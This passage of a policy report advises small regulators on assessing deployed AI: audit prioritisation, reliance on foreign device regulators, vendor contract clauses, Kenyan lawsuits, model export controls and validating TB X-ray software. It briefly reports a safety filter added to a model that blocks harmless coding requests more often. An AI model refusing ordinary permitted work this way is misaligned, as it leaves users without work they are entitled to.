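| General chatbot that nurses ask about doses | 8,000 (1) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 60 |
| Marking of practice essays in schools | 30,000 (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The scores give only a rough ranking. If the nurses' chatbot affected 12,000 patients instead of 8,000, its score would double to 36. Since unofficial use is easy to undercount, the office gives the chatbot more hours than its score alone would justify. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them keeps the top two and the bottom one in place and ties the other two, which is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

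The cash-transfer model gets the most time because nobody else has examined it. Suppose it refuses 80,000 households a year. Staff could reassess 200 randomly chosen refusals at 20 minutes each, which takes about 67 hours, and use the rest of the time to obtain the files and write up the results. If they found no wrong refusals, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 1,200 households a year. The check would detect a badly faulty model but could not prove that a model is nearly perfect.

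The ranking leaves out whether a finding would change a decision. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to first establish which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, and then to begin with light tests. For the farming service, an agronomist could start with 20 common questions. If two of the answers recommend a dangerous dose of pesticide, the office has grounds to demand a correction and can save most of its 45 hours. If the ministry has already decided to close the service next month, the office can skip the test.

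Five hours is enough to visit a school that uses the essay marker. Somebody should check that teachers there actually read the essays, because the marker's low score depends on it.

### How reliance works for medical devices

The X-ray program and the cash-transfer model have the same score, but the X-ray program gets fewer hours because a European body has already examined it. Medical regulators have used each other's work for years. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that a regulator use others' output whenever possible and put more of its own effort into work no foreign authority can do for it, including following up reports of harm, watching the market and overseeing local manufacture and distribution.

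The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, turned the principle into practical steps in February 2026. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) describes three main forms of reliance:

- In recognition, a regulator accepts another's decision with little or no review. Britain accepts some Australian certificates this way.
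- In an abridged review, it checks only certain points. Singapore does this for devices that a regulator it trusts has approved, if the intended use is essentially the same, and makes the final decision itself.
- In work-sharing, several regulators divide a task. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer serves several countries, and regulators outside the programme can use the reports too.

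A small office can often start relying on other regulators without a treaty. According to IMDRF, public information and documents from the manufacturer are often sufficient, and the other regulator need not take part. WHO says a regulator may interpret its existing rules to allow reliance, provided the law doesn't forbid it.

The office also has to choose which regulators to rely on. To help with this, WHO (2026) issued a transitional list of twelve medical device authorities in July 2026: those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the joint European network. Eglovitch (2026) explains in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* that after evaluation they may become full "WHO-listed authorities", a status that is replacing the older label "stringent regulatory authority".

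WHO built the list from authorities that its own prequalification programme already recognised and from the membership of IMDRF's management committee. It has not yet defined the exact scope of each designation. Being listed is therefore good evidence of an authority's general standing but weak evidence of how well it reviews AI software. WHO also leaves users to decide whether to use the list and to take responsibility for that decision.

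Countries can draw up shorter lists than WHO's. For AI devices in its two highest risk classes, South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, requires evidence of approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or of WHO prequalification. SAHPRA set this rule ten months before WHO's list appeared, and its list omits half of WHO's twelve authorities.

Whichever authority it relies on, a regulator must still confirm that the product is the same one that authority approved, record its own decision, and decide what happens if the other country later withdraws the product. It should also find out how the other regulator reached its decision. In one of IMDRF's examples, a regulator excludes low-risk devices from reliance because its partner exempts them from registration, so there is no assessment to use. IMDRF also suggests deciding whether to accept approvals that were themselves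 based on reliance, since three such approvals could all depend on one review.

Foreign regulators can also help after launch by sharing their decisions to withdraw products. But they will not hear about a patient the X-ray program missed in a district clinic unless someone in that district reports it.

### Where a foreign assessment stops applying

IMDRF recommends Brazil's definition of an "essentially identical" device as a starting point for checking that a product is the same one another regulator assessed. The device must have the same technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and results from safety and performance studies. This works well for a syringe, but software changes more often. The X-ray program, for example, has moved from version 3.0 to 3.2 since its European assessment.

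The American regulator, the FDA, can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes to an algorithm and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. An office that relies on such an approval needs the plan as well as the certificate, because otherwise it can't tell whether the approval covers the version in its clinics. As of September 2025, SAHPRA was waiting for IMDRF guidance before setting its own rules on these plans.

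A change in workflow can matter more than a new version of the program. The European certificate covers use alongside a radiologist, who could spot a case that the program missed. The 14 clinics may have bought the program because they have no radiologist. If so, they would be running the same code without the safety check that the European assessors assumed.

Local patients and equipment may also differ from those in the original study. Older X-ray machines may produce different images, and a change in disease prevalence changes the share of alerts that are correct. SAHPRA asks manufacturers whether a device trained on foreign data performs equally well on South Africans, and requires them to justify any gaps in the data. These differences are less prominent in IMDRF's playbook, whose annex lists five questions for judging a potential partner and puts differences in population, clinical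 practice and setting last, under "other factors".

Britain's plans suggest that these differences deserve more weight. Reid's *International Reliance* (2025) explains that the MHRA, Britain's device regulator, chose comparable countries partly for their similar populations, market size and rules. The government's *Response to international reliance UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* then extended the planned scheme to software. Reviewers will still look for evidence that no difference between the approving country and Great Britain makes the software less safe or effective, according to the law firm McDermott. If Britain needs that check for software from Canada or Australia, the check is more important for a country where diseases, equipment and staffing are different.

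For general-purpose chatbots, there is often no assessment from another regulator to accept. South Africa, like IMDRF, defines a medical device by its manufacturer's intended use. A company can therefore say that its general assistant is not intended for medical use, even if thousands of nurses ask it about doses. Leal and colleagues call this an expanding grey zone with considerable effects on public health.

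The office has to treat the nurses' chatbot as unassessed, even if the company publishes impressive test results for the underlying model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that a system adds instructions, data sources, filters and tools to a model, and that a model with high benchmark scores can still fail once it is part of such a system.

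Six questions settle most cases:

1. Did the foreign regulator examine this product itself, without exempting it or relying on someone else?
2. Is the version in use the one it examined, or one that an approved change plan covers?
3. Do staff here use the output for the same purpose and with the same human checks?
4. Did the studies include people like those the system will serve, in age, in illnesses and in how common the condition is?
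5. Are the language, records and equipment the same?
6. Is the approval still in force, and will the office hear of a recall or restriction?

If the vendor can't answer a question, the office should count the answer as no. If no other regulator examined the product, the office has no review to rely on. If the regulator examined a different version or use, the vendor should supply evidence about the difference. If only the people, language or equipment differ, the office can still accept the regulator's findings on security, software engineering and the manufacturer's quality controls, and test the system's performance itself.

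The X-ray program's certificate is in force but doesn't cover the version or use under review. The office could spend 10 of its 90 hours reviewing the vendor's record of changes since version 3.0, and 60 comparing the program's results with laboratory results for local patients, including some the program cleared. It could use the last 20 to arrange for a radiologist elsewhere to read a sample of the cleared images. The office would not need to re-examine the manufacturer's coding practices or cybersecurity, which it is less able to judge anyway.

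### The objection from sovereignty

Reliance gives foreign agencies influence over which products reach a country's patients, and those agencies don't answer to its citizens. WHO's list has no African authority and only one from Latin America. Reliance can also become a habit that keeps the local office from learning to do its own assessments.

WHO and IMDRF reply that reliance is voluntary and leaves the decision with the local regulator. IMDRF adds that no outside body should impose a reliance programme, and that a regulator should be free to change or end its own. In practice, an office with 400 hours that refused to rely on any foreign work would review one or two systems and leave the rest unexamined.

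I find no fault with the legal reply, but formal independence means little if a regulator could never discover a reason to disagree.

Political pressure can also limit a regulator's freedom. Dias notes that the EU's AI rules have already drawn threats of tariffs, and that most developing countries, especially those dependent on aid, could not withstand similar pressure. One sign that a regulator is independent is that it sometimes refuses a product, or attaches conditions to it, after a foreign regulator has approved it. IMDRF advises regulators to track where their decisions differ from those of other regulators, and why.

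South Africa's rule has another drawback. Read literally, it would require a Johannesburg company with a high-risk diagnostic tool, trained on data from South African patients, to get approval abroad or from WHO before it could sell the tool at home. IMDRF considers reliance more likely to bring benefits when it is voluntary and not the only route. A regulator could keep full local review available for such products, even if it could manage only one review a year.

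### Pooling the work

Countries can also share the work of assessment. The European network on WHO's list combines the regulators of 30 countries, so Malta has the same standing on it as Germany. That arrangement relies on shared laws and a single market, which other regions would need years to build, but neighbouring countries can start with a simpler one. If three countries use the X-ray program, one could examine the vendor's documents for all three, and each could spend its remaining hours checking the program on its own patients. HealthAI, which is building an international warning system for harm, runs a network of regulators through which countries could share these assessments.

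The international network of AI safety institutes does different work, though it may look like the obvious place to turn. Ten members set it up in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Kenya is the only developing country in it, as Dias points out, although India and China have their own institutes.

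The network's stated purpose is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI capabilities, and it does not license or inspect products. Its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly tests of what models can do. It does not cover how to build new tests, how to interpret results, attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether AI helps people perform a task. A ministry that wants to know whether a deployed tool is safe needs several of these.

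Some members of the network go further. Singapore's guidance deals directly with deployed systems, and members have run joint tests in several languages. But the institutes concentrate on frontier models, and the British one has no legal power to make companies share their models before release, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The American institute, CAISI, will use the network's discussions partly to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). A small regulator can learn methods from the network but should not expect it to check a hospital's software.

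The institutes' free software is more immediately useful. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) recommend open tools such as the British institute's Inspect, because evaluators can adapt them without building their own infrastructure. Singapore offers a similar tool, Moonshot, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* explains how to use it. Ireri and colleagues caution that such tools don't supply missing languages or local data, and that tests in a stable simulated setting may miss failures that appear when data or connections are poor.

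A pilot in Singapore also suggests that test questions are harder to share than software. The pilot, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. According to the pilot's main report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), the testers mostly used data specific to each application and rarely used ready-made benchmark data, except to check for harmful content in public-facing tools. Countries that share a language and treatment guidelines could still share many questions.

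Small offices should not repeat broad tests of models, which are worth running once for everyone. Dias reports that Stanford's HELM project, which compared 30 language models, paid $38,001 for access to the closed ones and used about 19,500 hours of processor time on the rest. To reduce the cost of local tests, Ireri and colleagues propose using small, cheap models for most of the work and passing only complex cases to expensive ones. They also suggest that institutions pool their demand for computing.

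The same idea can save experts' time if people check the automated part. The network's guidance recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. For the nurses' chatbot, the office could collect 400 real questions and have an LLM judge grade the answers. A pharmacist who needed 15 minutes per answer would take 100 hours to read all 400, but only 60 hours are available. If the judge flagged 60 answers, the pharmacist could read those and a random 40 of the other 340 in 25 hours. Finding two dangerous answers among the 40 would suggest that there were about 17 among the 340 that the judge passed, and the office would need a better judge or more of the pharmacist's time.

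## Securing information and control from a foreign vendor

An office needs the European vendor's record of changes to judge version 3.2 of the tuberculosis X-ray program, but few laws require the vendor to provide it. In *Enforcement Gaps in AI-for-Health Governance*, a Canadian student paper comparing Kenya and Ghana, Syed (2025) found that data protection law in both countries covers privacy but has no specific rules for auditing or monitoring an algorithm. Until such rules exist, most of a deployer's rights against a foreign company come from its contract, and the deployer has the most bargaining power before signing.

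### Who can truthfully disclaim what

When an AI system involves organisations in several countries, it can become unclear who is responsible for it, even if nobody lies. Suppose the X-ray vendor rents computers from an American cloud company whose data centre is in a third country. A local distributor installs the program, a foreign funder pays for it, and the district tuberculosis programme signs the distributor's contract. The March update changes how the program handles images from older X-ray machines. A woman with tuberculosis then scores 0.55, below the threshold of 0.60, and goes home untreated.

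| Party | What it could truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Vendor, in Europe | The certificate covers version 3.0 with a radiologist, and these clinics have no radiologist |
| Cloud company, in the United States | It rents out computers and never looks at the images |
| Distributor, in the capital | It installs the program and cannot see or alter the model |
| District programme | Nobody told it that the update changed scores on images from older machines |
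| Funder, abroad | It paid the bill but did not choose the threshold or run the clinics |

The harm came from a combination of an update, an old machine, a threshold and a missing radiologist, and no party was responsible for the combination. A local court can most easily reach the distributor and the district programme, but they know the least about the model.

A contract with the distributor binds only the distributor, so the district needs the vendor to sign as well, or to make written promises that the district can enforce directly. If the funder holds the contract, the health ministry may have no rights under it. Syed describes donor-funded health projects in Kenya and Ghana that run alongside government systems and bypass government oversight. A ministry can ask to be a party to such contracts, or to be given the right to enforce their terms.

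### Terms that restore some leverage

Nine terms would have helped the district programme.

| Term | Failure it prevents | Cost to the buyer | How the vendor may resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Nobody can reconstruct why the program cleared a patient | Secure storage, and a new privacy risk | Logs reveal trade secrets |
| Notice and retesting before a version change | An untested version reaches every clinic overnight | Staff hours for each retest | One customer can't hold up an update for everyone |
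| A fixed version | The system the office assessed turns into another one | Missed improvements | Old versions tie up computers and engineers |
| A deadline for reporting incidents | Clinics keep using a program with a fault the vendor knows about from another country | Someone must read the reports and act | Early reports may be wrong and invite lawsuits |
| Audit and publication rights | A critical report stays in a drawer | The auditor's fee | Competitors and attackers would read it |
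| A local legal representative | Lawyers argue for years about where to deliver court papers | A fee, which the vendor will pass on | It does no business in the country |
| Payment tied to measured performance | The buyer pays in full for a program that fails on local patients | A fair local measurement | Results depend on the clinics' staff and machines |
| Return of data | Patients' records disappear with the vendor | Regular copying and storage | The format is proprietary |
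| An exit plan | Clinics stop when the service stops | A fallback, and practice in using it | It will charge for help with the move |

A small buyer won't get all nine, and should start with the ones that require the least from the vendor. Logs are often the easiest to get. If the clinic's own software sends images out and receives scores back, the clinic can save a copy of both, with the date and version number. The vendor only has to report the version truthfully.

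Version changes are harder, because the vendor controls them. A plain clause might read:

> The supplier will tell us in writing 30 days before it changes the model, its instructions, its filters, its data sources or its alert threshold. During those 30 days it will keep the old version running for us and let us test the new one. It may fix an urgent security fault at once, but it must tell us the same day what it changed, and we may then stop using the service without paying for it.

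The security exception addresses the vendor's most reasonable objection. The 30 days' notice is useful only if the office has a test ready to run, which is a matter for post-deployment monitoring. Many products also run on another company's language model, and their vendors can't promise more notice than they get themselves. The buyer should ask to see the model company's terms before signing. Some model companies sell access to dated versions that stay fixed until the company retires them, and the contract can specify one of these versions.

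For audits, the clause has to deal with publication as well as access. Besides the child-welfare audit, Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a national job-matching algorithm, based on the records of more than 25,000 job seekers, which also never came out. They argue that publication is what turns an audit into accountability. A clause could say:

> We, or an auditor we choose, may test the service at any time and inspect its records on 10 days' notice. The supplier then has 20 days to point out factual errors and trade secrets. After that, anyone who took part in the audit may publish the findings, together with the supplier's reply.

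The word "anyone" matters, because the institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit were the ones that kept it back.

Tying payment to performance is less reliable when the test sample is small. Suppose the district withholds a fifth of the fee unless the program catches at least 85% of true cases in a local sample that includes 40 people with tuberculosis. A program that really catches 90% would fail by chance about one time in ten, and one that really catches 80% would pass about 29% of the time. The vendor will raise its price to cover the risk that a good program fails. A larger sample reduces both errors, and so does a payment that rises gradually with the result instead of depending on one cut-off. The buyer should also expect the vendor to concentrate on whatever the contract measures.

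The exit plan should not depend on the vendor's help at the end, when it may be bankrupt or under orders to stop:

> Every month the supplier will send a complete copy of our records to a computer we control, in a format we can open without the supplier's software. Once a year we will switch the service off for a day and work without it. If the service ends for any reason, we owe nothing for the time after it ends.

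On a day without the program, the X-ray clinics might send everyone with a persistent cough for a sputum test. The district would then learn, before a real outage, how many tests the laboratory can handle.

### Borrowing from existing guidance

A ministry can start from the model clauses for public buyers of AI that the European Commission has hosted since 2023. A 2025 update offers a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover technical documentation, logs, human oversight and audits, and a lawyer can attach them to a contract. But they leave out payment, liability and applicable law, which matter most when the vendor is abroad.

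The US Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on buying AI is stronger on lock-in, telling federal agencies to seek portable data and models and clear pricing. The British government's 2020 guidelines and the World Economic Forum's toolkit of the same year deal more with the buying process, including what problem the buyer wants to solve, who should be on the team, and when to assess the risks. They are more useful before a tender than in a dispute. A small ministry could take the technical clauses from the European model and the portability terms from the American memorandum, then add its own terms on a local representative and the end of service.

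All of this guidance is easier to follow for a buyer whose business vendors need. The US government has proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys as it chooses, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. A district tuberculosis programme lacks the bargaining power to demand such terms, but it can usually press a local distributor that wants the sale.

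### What Kenyan courts have achieved

If a contract is missing or a vendor ignores it, the people affected may have to go to court. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias) follows three lawsuits against Meta, the American owner of Facebook. None concerns a contract to supply AI, but all three tested whether operating through a chain of other companies can put a company outside a court's jurisdiction.

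Daniel Motaung reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor to Meta. He sued both companies in May 2022 over his working conditions. Meta replied that its companies were American and Irish and lay outside the court's jurisdiction. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case, after Motaung's lawyers argued that it offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. Meta challenged that ruling, and the court did not give Motaung permission to serve papers abroad until January 2024, 20 months after he filed. A legal representative in Kenya would have made most of this dispute over jurisdiction unnecessary.

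In the second case, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. A judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they did the work in Meta's software. The court looked at who controlled the work as well as who signed the employment contract. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue. An X-ray vendor in Europe that controls every update could face a similar argument about control, though a judge would have to extend the reasoning from employment to the supply of software.

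The third case is closest to AI oversight. In Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the petitioners allege that Facebook's algorithm recommended posts inciting violence during Ethiopia's civil war. Kenya's High Court refused to dismiss the petition in April 2025. Capital FM reported that the judge found jurisdiction over violations by content moderators based in Kenya, so a company with no staff or contractors there might still be outside the court's jurisdiction. The court also sent the case to a bench of several judges because it raised novel questions, according to Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025).

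These rulings concern whether the cases can be heard. No court had held a trial when Nothias spoke about the cases in March 2026, almost four years after the first filing. Rulings in the two moderators' cases had been due that February, but the court postponed them (Capital News, 2026). Amnesty International (2025) notes that companies like Meta can use their terms of service to restrict which courts hear claims. A deployer should check for such a clause before accepting a vendor's standard terms.

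Worldcoin scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb and gave them cryptocurrency in return. Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) lists companies in the United States, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands among the respondents, along with an Orb operator, Platinum De Plus. In June 2022, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the companies to restrict their data processing, but they replied that they would continue.

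The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, and other organisations went to court in August 2023. Late in the case, the companies objected that they had not been properly served abroad. The judge rejected this because their agents in Kenya had accepted the papers and their Nairobi lawyers had taken part without protest. In May 2025 she held that the companies had processed the data unlawfully and sent it abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions. She barred them from collecting more data without a proper impact assessment or by offering cryptocurrency in exchange for consent. She also ordered them to delete the existing data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision.

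The commissioner's office later confirmed that the company had erased all the scans from 2023, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling*. The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion and praised the office for ensuring compliance. This is a concrete result against a group of foreign companies, although a regulator can't easily prove that no copy survives on a server abroad. The judgment that led to the deletion came 20 months after the application.

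Worldcoin was easier to reach than Meta for several reasons. The law required registration and an impact assessment before anyone processed biometric data, so the court could check whether the companies had done both. The Orbs and their operators were in Kenya. The claimants also asked for a ban and for the data to be deleted, which required less evidence than showing that an algorithm contributed to a killing. Requiring every AI vendor to register and name a local agent before its product is used would give a regulator some of the same advantages at little expense.

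### When the service ends

A vendor that honours its contract may still go out of business. Babylon, a British digital health company, ran a consultation service in Rwanda called Babyl under a ten-year agreement with the government that began in 2020. More than two million people had registered. When the parent company collapsed in 2023, the Rwandan service closed too, although its nurses and doctors were in Rwanda. The exit clause therefore requires monthly copies of the records rather than a promise to hand them over at the end, which a failed company might be unable to keep.

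Financially healthy companies also withdraw products. In April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove a preview version of GPT-4.5 from its developer interface in July. A software firm can switch models in three months, but a ministry that needs an ethics committee, a new translation of the instructions and a local test may not be able to. Its contract should therefore run no longer than the model inside the product will be available, or specify who will pay for switching to a new one.

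On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department placed both under export controls after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

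The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks in which users in the United States and abroad had no access. Some American organisations had already regained Mythos 5, while most foreign partners were still waiting. The immediate damage was small because, as Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council notes, few institutions depended on models that new. But Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that the loss of access had significantly harmed its business.

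The legal position is more worrying than the outage. Foreign users had no notice and no way to appeal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written soon after the order, pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, and called the order's breadth unprecedented. The outage reached Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it does, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have less reason to complain.

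Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026) reported a milder statement from a European Commission spokesman, who said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

It is disputed whether this was a single episode. The executive order of 2 June that set up government review of new models expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls makes the review voluntary in name only. Conner is a sharp critic of the administration, though he accepts that the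 action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign regulator that wants to test a model before release therefore can't be sure that the company is free to agree.

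No contract term would have kept Fable 5 running, because a company will obey its own government first. A contract could only have settled the refund. Anthropic had also added a filter to the restored model that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users get a notice when this happens. A buyer whose contract required notice of changes to "the model" might not have been told about the new filter, so the sample clause also names filters.

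### Running an open-weight model locally

A deployer can avoid most of these risks by running a model itself. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and some companies publish them for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. That appeals to hospitals because they can keep the same version for as long as they want, patients' data stays in the building, and nobody can withdraw the model. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, written just after the June order, reports that the shutdown sped up efforts by businesses and governments to get access "that no one else can terminate".

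The same independence means that no vendor has to report incidents or repair faults, so the hospital becomes responsible for security and for replacing a failed server. Whether a local model is cheaper than a hosted one depends mostly on how many questions staff ask. Suppose a hosted model costs two cents a question, while a local server and part of an engineer's salary cost $25,000 a year. The local model is then cheaper above 1.25 million questions a year. A hospital whose nurses ask 40,000 questions a year would pay $800 for the hosted model. Penda Health, with more than 1,000 visits a day and perhaps three or four calls to the model per visit, would be near the break-even point.

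Hosting a closed American model on local servers is a poor way to secure control over it. Abdillahi explains that US export controls generally follow the technology and the company, not the location of the machine. She also warns that switching to Chinese suppliers replaces one foreign dependence with another, and that their models have content controls that suit the Chinese state. Running Chinese weights locally removes the risk of a cut-off, but those controls may be built into the weights, so a local evaluation should include questions on which the Chinese state has a view.

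For a small deployer, an open model may be most practical as a fallback. A clinic whose software can change models, as Penda's can, could switch within a day to a smaller open model, perhaps for a narrower set of tasks. The clinic would need to have already tested that model on its own notes, because an untested fallback would be no safer than an untested update.

### Buying together

Several countries can also negotiate as one customer. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines this way for its members since the late 1970s. If three countries each use the X-ray program on 60,000 people, they could offer the vendor one contract covering 180,000, with a single legal representative for the region and a common notice period. The vendor would also save on negotiation, which gives it a reason to accept.

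Abdillahi wants African governments to go further and bargain as a bloc for access to the most advanced models. She cites the 1990s dispute over United States restrictions on exports of strong encryption. The European Union negotiated as a bloc and won relief for its members first, while African states benefited later and had no part in shaping the outcome. She calls joint negotiation the most urgent option because data centres take years to build and home-grown models would take perhaps a decade.

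The June 2026 interruption is weak evidence for that timetable. Access came back in less than three weeks, and the African Union probably could not have agreed on a position in that time. A bloc is more likely to be useful beforehand, by negotiating agreements with companies and Washington that promise notice or a transition period. Joint buying also creates a risk that one faulty update or export order could interrupt service for every member at once. A joint contract with two suppliers would reduce that risk but give up some of the discount.

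### Subsidised access and its conditions

Many deployers will never negotiate a price, because a funder pays or the vendor gives the service away. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership that includes grants, credits for using Anthropic's model Claude, and technical support. Quartz (2026) reports that the foundation provides grants and programme design, while Anthropic provides the credits and staff time. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* reports that the partnership is four times the size of the foundation's deal with OpenAI.

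The case for the partnership is strong where people would otherwise get nothing. Anthropic says 4.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries lack essential health services, and a company selling at market prices has little reason to serve them. The largest part will focus on health, including work with ministries on outbreak detection, supplies and where to send staff. Other parts will pay for reading and arithmetic apps in sub-Saharan Africa and India. The partners also plan to release datasets on local crops and benchmarks for farming and education, which a ministry could use to test any company's model, even after the partnership ends.

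The credits raise a worry about dependence because a ministry can spend them only on Claude, whereas it can spend a grant on any supplier. Over four years its staff will write instructions, connect records and train colleagues around one company's product, all of which will make leaving more expensive. Anthropic gave only a total for the grants, credits and support, so an outsider can't tell how much of it partners could spend elsewhere. The company also didn't say what partners will pay in the fifth year. It will help write some of the benchmarks governments use to judge its model, so an independent group should at least check the questions and add some that Anthropic has not seen.

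Funders could reduce these risks more easily than ministries can, because they have the money vendors want. A foundation negotiating a $200 million programme could obtain, for every recipient at once, notice of changes, access to logs, monthly copies of data and a limit on prices after the subsidy ends. It could also give part of the support in cash so recipients can maintain a fallback from another supplier. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that no major funder yet makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. But funders can change their routines. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an ethics screening of AI systems during the pandemic and then kept it as a standing internal tool. Even without a funder's help, a ministry offered free credits can get written confirmation of what the service will cost when the credits run out before it connects any patient records.

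## Testing a scoring or diagnostic system on the local population

A contractual right to test a system is useful only to an office that can design a test and afford to run it. For a system that scores people, the test is a local validation, in which staff compare the scores with the correct answers for a sample of the people the system will serve. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a good example because several teams have tested it in poorer countries and published their results. It is also widely used. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) cites a South African programme that had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024.

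### What WHO has settled

Validation begins with the decision that depends on the score. At the 14 clinics in the invented X-ray example, anyone who scores above 0.60 gives sputum for a laboratory test and everyone else goes home. The office therefore needs to know what share of people with tuberculosis score 0.60 or below and go home untested, and how many tests the laboratory will have to run.

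Since 2021, WHO has advised that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. WHO (2025) kept this conditional recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, describes the evidence behind it as low to moderate in certainty. Six products met WHO's standards in an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), and anyone they flag still needs a confirmatory test before treatment. In September, WHO (2026) announced that it was extending its prequalification programme to tuberculosis screening technologies.

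In draft requirements for that programme, WHO (2024) asked manufacturers to state the exact software version and explain why any study of an earlier version still applies. The draft covers only products meant to replace a human reader, so it would not cover the invented program, which is certified for use alongside a radiologist. The draft leaves health ministries to find out whether the software improves care in their own populations. A small office can thus use WHO's work to narrow down the products, but it still has to choose a threshold and check the result on its own patients.

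### Why results do not travel

Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, slightly better than WHO's minimum target for a high-sensitivity screening test (90% and 60%). Two districts each use it on 10,000 people.

| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 200 | 50 |
| Cases the program catches | 180 | 45 |
| Cases it misses | 20 | 5 |
| People flagged without tuberculosis | 2,940 | 2,985 |
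| Positive predictive value | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Sputum tests per case found | 17 | 67 |

The program is equally accurate in both districts. But if sputum tests cost $10 each, a ministry would spend about $170 on tests for each case found in the first district and $670 in the second. If it budgeted for the second district using the first district's results, it would run out of money.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too, although people often treat them as fixed properties of a product. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* compared the products on the same set of X-rays, with a laboratory test as the reference. Six matched an expert reader. Most did worse on people with a history of tuberculosis, and some products' results varied with the type of X-ray machine. A district with many former patients or old machines could therefore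 get worse results from a product that did well elsewhere. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports accuracy as ranges because WHO could not combine the figures across products and evaluations.

The same score can also mean different things. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* reports that programmes in South Africa and Bangladesh found that the ideal threshold differed between settings, products, and versions of a single product. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, point out that developers update this software often, unlike a traditional diagnostic test, so it needs constant evaluation. The threshold of 0.60 at the 14 clinics may have been chosen for version 3.0, so it should not be assumed to suit version 3.2.

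### How many people to test

The number of true cases in the sample determines how precisely an office can measure sensitivity. The usual formula, for 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

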